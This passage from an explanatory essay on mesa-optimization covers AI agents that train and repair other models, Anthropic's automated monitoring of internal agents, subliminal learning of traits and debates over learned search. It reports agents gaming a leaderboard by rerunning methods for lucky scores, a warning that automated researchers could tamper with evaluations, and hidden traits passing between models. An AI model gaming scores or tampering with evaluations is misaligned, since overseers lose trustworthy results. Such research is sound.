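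$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to maximize the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks. Closing 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third gives an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't neglect any benchmark.

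The best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure comes from the best of about 150 scored methods.

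If chance alone moves each score by 2 points (one standard deviation), the best of 150 equally good methods will appear about 5 points too good on average. Some agents exploited this by running the same method again in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and 26 of these were reruns of this kind. None of the methods the paper reports came from cheating, although one lucky rerun made the top three on its leaderboard.

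Repairs can also have side effects. The ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by roughly 10 to 12 points in five of them. The check on general abilities did not flag these drops because the samples were too small to rule out chance.

These agents are weaker evidence for mesa-optimization than those in PostTrainBench. People wrote the loop, the scoring rule and the instruction to rank alternatives, and the best method came from a leaderboard. The models contributed the ideas and the code. They might search internally for a good idea or recall one. For flattery, 98% of the methods followed the same approach from earlier research, which is consistent with recall.

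Another experiment in the paper is relevant to the middling-competence argument. Claude Sonnet 5 had to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (158 against 156 on a general index of capabilities). Sonnet could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried over 50 solutions, the best of which used about 2,400 examples. The repaired model scored 65% in an automated audit of its behavior, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training.

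So a creator can improve the behavior of a model it trains without being more capable than that model. But people had already chosen the ten failures and built the audit that measured them, and the early version had received some alignment training. The hard part of delegation is dealing with failures that nobody has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also warn that an automated researcher that optimized harder for a high score could tamper with the evaluation.

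### How much of the work do developers hand over?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its own AI research Claude carries out. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company uses a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human in the loop). By August, 26% of the work was at level 4, where Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction and a person supervises, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work had reached level 5.

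The supervision is largely automatic. About 30,000 agents were active at any time on the company's main internal platform, and a monitor checked each action before execution. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in August. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people saw about 50 of them.

Anthropic produced these figures itself, and according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, it derived the index from internal records such as Slack messages. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since reviewed related unpublished results and interviewed staff at Anthropic's invitation. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's main finding that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al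 doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives a wide uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and says that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment more than usual.

METR found that the staff use the models mainly as assistants and that progress doesn't yet depend on fully autonomous contributions. This is compatible with a 26% share at level 4, where a person still sets and supervises each task, though the word "leads" suggests more independence than that. Both reports measure who does the work, but a model could do most of it without being a mesa-optimizer, because following well-known research routines doesn't require an internal search.

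### What passes from one model to another

In the maze, the objective got worse at each step. Work on *subliminal learning* shows that a trait can also survive a step that ought to have removed it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the original 2025 experiments by Cloud and colleagues. They told one model, the teacher, to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers. The resulting data contained numbers like "845, 778, 982" and no mention of cats. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on these numbers, and it sometimes took on the obsession. When asked for its favorite animal, the student might answer with a pun about cats.

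Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B. Another group found it in Gemma-3-4B. The training data contained no noticeable sign of the unwanted traits, which should concern anyone who relies on reading the data to keep such traits out of a new model.

The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Its experiments use open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Even if LoRA is responsible, the effect could matter in practice, because many agents in PostTrainBench chose LoRA for their training runs, and GPT-5.3 Codex used it almost every time.

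A creator could therefore pass on traits unintentionally. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues happened to block the most direct route, which is training on the creator's own text. They didn't let agents train a model on their own outputs or those of any stronger model, so that improvements would come from the method.

Subliminal learning doesn't ensure that a student inherits its teacher's alignment, though. The effect is unreliable in some models, and a bad trait could pass as easily as a good one. It also concerns a trait rather than an objective. The teacher wasn't trying to create anything, since people wrote its prompt and ran the fine-tuning, and no one has shown that either model searches for answers that promote cats. To test whether objectives are inherited, researchers would need a teacher whose internal search they have already located, as they largely have in the Sokoban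 network. They could then train a student on the teacher's outputs and check whether the student also searches for the same thing.

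## When training would favor several levels of search, and how the cases compare

The table puts the same four questions to all six cases.

| Case | Which levels optimize? | For what objective? | On what evidence? | What goes wrong between levels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-throwing agent | Policy, action and prediction | Smallest margin, shortest flight, smallest S | A programmer wrote all three searches | The action search picks throws whose peaks look too high, and the margin hides it |
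| Recurrent network that learns from rewards | Training, and nothing else for certain | Reward | Its choices fit a planner and a running count equally well | The learned rule assumes something that is false of new tasks |
| Sokoban network | Training, and probably one learned search | Reward, and roughly an open path from each box to a target | Researchers read its plans, changed them and traced the weights | It moves before the plan is ready |
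| Transformers that fit numbers | Training, and probably one learned solver | Prediction error, and error on the numbers so far | Matching weights in one layer, probes and matching errors in deeper networks | The solver gets the wrong pairs or the wrong step size |
| Predictor of other optimizers | Agents inside the universal prior, in theory | The agents' own aims | An argument, plus persona features that change a language model's answers | Forecasts could come to serve whoever is being forecast |
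| Agent that trains models | Gradient descent, and plausibly the agent with its tools | Loss on the chosen data, and a benchmark score | Records of repeated attempts, but no search located in the network | The agent games the score, or its model learns another objective |

There is no good evidence that any learned system in the table runs more than one search below training. The ball-throwing agent has three levels only because a programmer built them in. Researchers may have hardly looked for a second learned level, or training may rarely favor one.

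### How much search to leave for run time

Hubinger and colleagues have a small model of when training would produce even one. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of candidates, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend them on ready-made responses, or on a network that searches for a response when it meets a task. If the environment contains N kinds of task that have nothing in common, training has to divide its ready-made responses among all of them, whereas a search can apply its full power x to whichever task comes up. Write f(x) for the training effort needed to get a network that can search with power x. Training then does best with

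$$x^* = \arg\max_{x}\ \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

For example, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be x². The slope of the expression is 1 − 2x/N, which is zero at x = N/2. Search can't use more than the budget, so x can't exceed √1,000, or about 31.6.

| Kinds of task (N) | Best x | Bits per task with search | Bits per task without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 35 | 25 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 10 |

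With 10 kinds of task, search adds almost nothing. With 100, training should put everything into it.

The paper calls this a toy model, and its footnotes list several weak points. It's unclear how to count N, since an environment can have the same broad features everywhere but completely random details. The model also assumes that finding an optimizer takes the same effort however varied the environment is, which is only roughly true.

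The shape of f also matters. Suppose a search is useless until most of its parts are in place, so that it takes 100 bits before it does anything. Search then makes things worse by 7.5 bits per task when N is 10, but still helps by 7.5 when N is 40. Gradient descent may also never cross such a threshold, because it improves a network in small steps and a partial search algorithm brings no benefit. Hubinger and colleagues call this a question of *reachability*.

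### Does the argument repeat one level down?

Hubinger and colleagues apply their model to a single learned level. The extension below is not in their paper, and nobody has tested it.

A planner that works on a task meets smaller problems on the way, such as predicting what each option would lead to. Put the planner in the place of training, with x as its budget. Let M be the number of different kinds of small problem in the task, y the power of a further search on each one, and g(y) the effort of setting that search up. The planner should maximize

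$$\frac{x - g(y)}{M} + y$$

With x = 20, g(y) = y² and M = 4, the best y is 2, which gives each small problem 6 bits instead of 5. The limit on y is √20, about 4.5, compared with 31.6 for the level above, so further levels soon have very few bits available.

But this describes a planner that sets up a new inner search for every task, which is closer to creating an optimizer than to calling one. Training could instead build the inner search into the weights once. Then M would no longer matter, and the relevant number would be how many kinds of small problem there are across all tasks. If 40 tasks have 10 small problems each and none recur, there are 400 kinds, and each ready-made response would get 2.5 bits. The case for search is therefore stronger at the inner level than at the outer one.

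But small problems usually recur. A person who runs different errands every week still walks to the car the same way. The ball-throwing agent has only one kind of prediction problem, which a formula solves, because every ball obeys the same law whatever the height of the ledge. So the argument for search applies to the parts of a task only when they vary about as much as the tasks themselves, which I'd guess is fairly rare.

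### What nested search costs

In the model, running a search costs nothing once training has found it. In practice, nested searches multiply. Suppose an agent compares 100 policies, tries each one by considering 50 actions, and predicts the result of each action with 20 steps of gradient descent. That takes

$$100 \times 50 \times 20 = 100{,}000$$

steps. If an amortized predictor gives the answer in one step, the total falls to 5,000. If training has already fixed the policy, as it had for the ball-throwing agent, each decision takes 50 × 20 = 1,000 steps. With both changes it takes 50.

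Amortizing a level moves its computation to an earlier time. The agent's designers might need 10,000 solved examples to train the fast predictor, and the slow predictor would take 200,000 steps to produce them. The fast predictor saves 95,000 steps each time the agent runs the full search, so by the third search it has saved more steps than the examples took to produce, not counting the computation used to train it. However, the fast predictor may be wrong on cases unlike its examples, which a search can work out.

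In a single pass, a network's number of layers limits how many steps it can run in sequence, but a wide network can run many computations at once. It could run all 5,000 predictions in parallel using about 20 layers, plus a few more to pick the best option. This doesn't work if each policy depends on how the previous one performed, because 100 rounds of 20 steps make 2,000 steps in sequence.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* found that transformers can learn a parallel algorithm for finding a route through a graph, which is a set of points with connections between them. For each point, the transformer stored the set of points reachable from it within a certain number of steps, and each layer extended these sets. The number of points the transformer could cover grew exponentially with the number of layers. But transformers had more trouble learning the task as the graphs grew, and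 making the models larger didn't help. So training can fail to find a search algorithm even when the model has the capacity to run it.

Searches of unknown length are even harder for one pass. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that a network of fixed depth can perform a fixed list of operations but struggles when it has to decide, from what it has found so far, whether to continue. A recurrent network can continue for as long as it needs, and so can a language model that writes out its reasoning, because each token (a word or part of one) it writes becomes input to the next pass. At one token per step, the full nested search would take 100,000 tokens, and the version with a fast predictor would take 5,000, which is a realistic length for current models.

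### Short programs against fast ones

Hubinger and colleagues give another reason to expect search, besides the diversity of tasks. Training tends to favor simple solutions, and a search can be a very compressed way to write down a complicated policy. For example, storing the route through a maze with 5,000 forks, each with two exits, takes 5,000 bits. A program that can solve any maze might be shorter, so a training process that strongly favored short programs could produce a general maze solver from only one maze.

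A preference for fast programs instead favors the stored route, which needs no search. Hubinger and colleagues offer a conjecture they call speculative: the smallest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer, and neither is the circuit with the fewest sequential steps.

In an August 2022 exchange about whether gradient descent favors short programs, Ivan Vendrov argued in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that people expect search because *programmers* like short programs. The shortest program for sorting a list may be one that shuffles it until it happens to be in order, which is a very slow search. Gradient descent instead looks for the weights that make the best use of a fixed amount of computation, perhaps 50 steps in a row with 100 million multiplications each. Any computation used to compare candidates can't be used to produce a better direct answer.

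Vendrov allowed for exceptions, such as random mazes, where no shortcut exists and search is the only good method. He also thought evolution was a poor guide to gradient descent. A genome is far too small to specify a brain's connections one by one, so it has to encode compact rules for building the brain, whereas gradient descent sets every weight directly.

John Wentworth replied two days later in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) that Vendrov had the wrong picture of search. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store notices that their calendar is nearly full, finds a free hour, and then picks a shop near wherever they'll be, instead of coming up with complete plans and scoring them. Wentworth calls a process general-purpose search if it takes any goal from a wide range and returns a plan that achieves it, however it finds that plan.

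Such a search needs rules of thumb, and it can produce them by *relaxing* the problem, which means ignoring most of the constraints. Without walls, the shortest route through a maze is a straight line, so the straight-line distance to the exit helps in choosing which corridor to try first. A*, the standard search algorithm, uses distances in this way. These rules of thumb depend much more on the environment than on the goal. A map of slow roads helps with almost any trip, so a model can learn it once during training and use it in every search.

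Wentworth's argument bears on nesting because the kind of search he describes calls itself. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it looks for routes to San Francisco or Sacramento, each of which is a smaller problem of the same type. A system that can accept any goal can give itself these subgoals, and it needs only one search procedure for all of them. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger would presumably have counted this as one optimizer. Counting each search separately gives many optimizers, each with an objective just set by the search above it.

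In a comment on Wentworth's post, Vendrov partly conceded. He wrote that general methods for producing rules of thumb were a strong argument for inner optimizers that resemble A*. He also accepted the argument from self-calling search, but only for recurrent networks, and transformers were not recurrent, though long written reasoning has since given them something similar. He did not accept that gradient descent favors short descriptions. Large networks are usually thought to generalize because training keeps their weights small, which is a different kind of simplicity. He argued that if GPT-3 contained a short description, people should be able to shrink the model by a factor of 10 to 100, but they had managed a factor of about 2 before it got much worse. Another commenter thought that the two kinds of simplicity might be nearly equivalent, and that a factor of 2 was already a lot.

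Vendrov and Wentworth also continued to disagree about the meaning of "search". Vendrov would say that a person who considers a few dozen possibilities and otherwise relies on analogies is hardly searching, while Wentworth considers this good search. The 2019 definition doesn't settle the disagreement, since it requires candidates and a score but no particular number of candidates.

### Direct and amortized optimization

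Beren Millidge's post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes *direct* optimizers, which work out a solution to each problem when they encounter it, from *amortized* optimizers, which apply a mapping learned in training.

Direct and amortized optimizers benefit differently from more computing power. A chess program that searches directly needs only the rules, and with enough time it will find the best move even if no one has ever played it. An amortized player needs millions of games, and more computing power only brings it closer to the best summary of those games. Its behavior in new positions should therefore stay fairly close to the play in those games, whereas a direct optimizer can depart from its past behavior by any amount. This means the people who train an amortized system can influence it through the data, while a direct optimizer's behavior depends almost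 entirely on its objective.

Most strong systems combine search with amortized optimization. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used amortized guesses about good moves to start its search and amortized estimates to score positions without playing them out. Millidge expects advanced AI to be a mixture in which the amortized part dominates, though he is very uncertain. People seem to do something similar, relying on habit in familiar situations and planning in difficult new ones.

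In these terms, a mesa-optimizer is a direct optimizer that appears inside a system trained to be amortized. Millidge thought this would be hard within one pass of a fixed-depth network, but easier across several passes if the model could save notes for later passes.

### Selection and control

This leaves out systems that steer toward an outcome without comparing candidates. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*, a response to the 2019 paper, calls the usual kind of optimizer a *selection* process. It can try any candidate, learn how good it is and try another, and only the final choice counts. A *control* process has only one run. A heat-seeking missile adjusts its course repeatedly, but it cannot fly a second path and compare the two. It might have a model of where the target is heading and still set its course with a formula instead of a search.

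Demski classes slot machines as a control problem because every pull costs or earns real money, even though a player can choose any arm at any time. The recurrent network that learned from rewards was therefore solving a control problem. A running count works well as a controller, so the network didn't need to be an optimizer in the 2019 sense to be effective. A controller can also be dangerous without being an optimizer. Demski suggests that it could steer powerfully toward the wrong outcome, though he wouldn't expect it to plan a betrayal in advance, since that seems to require search.

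Selection and control processes often contain each other. A chess program is a controller during a game, because it can't take moves back, but it runs a selection process before each move. A good selection process also has to choose which candidate to test next, since every test uses computation. Demski points out that it may build a model of which candidates are likely to do well and then search that model.

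Nesting saves work when searching for the best next test saves more steps than it takes. Suppose each test takes 1,000 steps and a blind search needs 100 tests, or 100,000 steps. If the system spends 500 steps before each test on finding the most informative one, it might need only 20 tests, for a total of 20 × 1,500 = 30,000 steps. Agents that train other models are in this position because a training run takes hours and thinking about the next one takes minutes.

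### Do reasoning models search?

Much of this debate predates reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. This text often reads like a search, with options, objections and changes of mind.

A model can find an answer in fewer attempts if it learns from its failures. Suppose a problem has 100 equally likely answers. A model that forgets its earlier guesses needs 100 attempts on average. If it remembers its failures, it needs about 50. If each failure also rules out half of the remaining answers, it needs about 7. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) analyzes this mathematically, treating the model's first guesses as a prior probability distribution that changes as the model reflects on its errors.

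In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play four-in-a-row against one another on a 4-by-9 board. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, they used GPT-5 to turn each of 9,696 chains of thought into a tree of the moves considered. The models looked ahead 1.78 moves on average, counting both players' moves, while earlier research estimated that people look ahead 4 to 6. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but looking further ahead made no difference once the researchers controlled for this. With the same weights, GPT-OSS-120B built larger trees and won more games when run at its high-effort setting.

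To find out which parts of the tree determined the move, they compared a formula that uses the whole tree, including the opponent's best replies, with a short-sighted one that scores only the position right after each possible move. The short-sighted formula predicted the choices better for every model they analyzed. When only one formula was right, it was the short-sighted one in 1,236 cases and the whole-tree formula in 512. They also deleted paragraphs from the reasoning and found that the moves depended mostly on the shallow parts.

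This result bears on nested optimizers because looking for the opponent's best reply is a second search, with the opposite objective, inside the player's own. The models wrote down parts of that inner search but then mostly chose moves as if they hadn't. Their choices could still account for threats already on the board, which the short-sighted formula also counts. The analysis doesn't cover the leading commercial models, because their makers release only summaries of the reasoning.

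Other evidence is mixed. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, describe models that repeat themselves, take invalid steps and do much worse as problems get harder. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini still found the best plans on block-stacking puzzles too complex for standard planning programs. The paper concludes that the model searches in its written reasoning, based partly on the finding that the reasoning's length grows in proportion to the plan's complexity. Proportional growth could also mean that the model looks up each obstacle once and rarely explores alternatives, which would be efficient but involve little search. This study, too, had access only to summaries of the reasoning.

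Some researchers teach models to search by training them on records of search algorithms, including the dead ends. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) reviews this work and notes that backtracking helps on some tasks but not others. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) adds an outer search. At certain points, the model pauses to try several ways of continuing its reasoning, looking one step ahead, and favors the most promising. If the reasoning itself contains a search, there are two levels of search, and people designed the outer one.

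### Search that nobody writes down

A model might also plan without writing anything. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" if "accountant" will follow. In the model with 14 billion parameters, features for "accountant" were active before the article and helped to produce "an". Switching them off made the right article less likely, and strengthening them where a model had failed made it more likely. Smaller models had the beginnings of this mechanism. With rhyming couplets, even the large models often represented a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it.

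The model represents a goal that influences an earlier choice, and this effect is stronger in larger models. There is no sign that the model scores several possible nouns and compares them, so under the strict definition it may be planning without optimizing.

Looped models come closer. They pass their activity through the same layers many times before answering, and researchers can read off the current answer after every round. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, did this for a 3.5-billion-parameter model answering 260 multiple-choice questions. The model typically spread its probability over the four options, then favored one. In 32% of cases it later switched to another, and the abandoned answer was usually the one most similar to the question's wording. The probabilities took 54% more rounds to settle when the wrong options were plausible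 than when they were obviously unrelated.

Cui and Ye call this search. But the question supplied all the candidates, and a system that gradually collects evidence would also switch answers sometimes. To show that the system is searching, researchers would have to find the score and change it, as the Sokoban researchers did with plans. This is hard, and *Searching for Searching for Search*, a post mostly written in 2022 by someone who had worked on the problem, warns that looking for search inside networks may be too conceptually confused to be worth pursuing.

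### Which kinds of nesting these pressures favor

A single search with amortized helpers, as in Meta's robot planner or AlphaGo, takes the least compute. It keeps the benefit of search where tasks vary without multiplying the compute of one search by that of another, so it should be much more common than search at every level.

If a second search appears, it will probably be a search that calls itself. Such a search takes little extra training because the machinery already exists, and it suits problems that break into smaller versions of themselves. It also needs a way to repeat steps, so it is more likely in recurrent networks and written reasoning than in a single pass. An inner search that decides what to test next is also plausible if each test takes a lot of time or compute. Two separate search modules inside one pass would be the most surprising, because training would have to find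 both and the network would have to run both within a fixed number of layers.

Created optimizers avoid the problem in another way. An agent that trains a model does the training once and can then run the model with little compute, so creating a model is a form of amortizing. The same pressure that works against nested search inside a network gives an agent with access to computers a reason to build new systems. Most of these systems needn't be optimizers, as the small models in PostTrainBench show.

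### When a level's objective matters

A penalty on running time makes mesa-optimizers less likely, but it makes those that do appear more likely to pursue a *proxy*, something that merely tends to go along with the real goal. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a proxy can save a lot of computation. A child who cared only about passing on its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of having children twenty years later, which takes much longer than disliking pain.

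This should be worse for nested searches, because the inner search must score many candidates. If it considers 50 actions, judging each by the outer goal with a 20-step prediction takes 1,000 steps in total, while a one-step proxy takes only 50. Anything that makes the nested search practical to run also tends to make the objectives of its levels diverge.

The transformers that solve a fitting problem can do little harm in this way, because the candidates they search over aren't actions. When an inner search chooses among actions, the danger grows with the number of options. For example, a delivery planner that minimizes driving time is harmless if it can choose only among three roads, but it may send the van through a park if it can choose any passable surface in the city.

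As a simple precaution, the outer level can use its own goal to judge the inner search's winner before acting on it. This takes 20 steps instead of 1,000 and would catch the van in the park, but it wouldn't recover a better route that the inner search had already discarded. It also works only if the answer comes back to the outer level, and a created optimizer with its own access to the world doesn't need to send it back.
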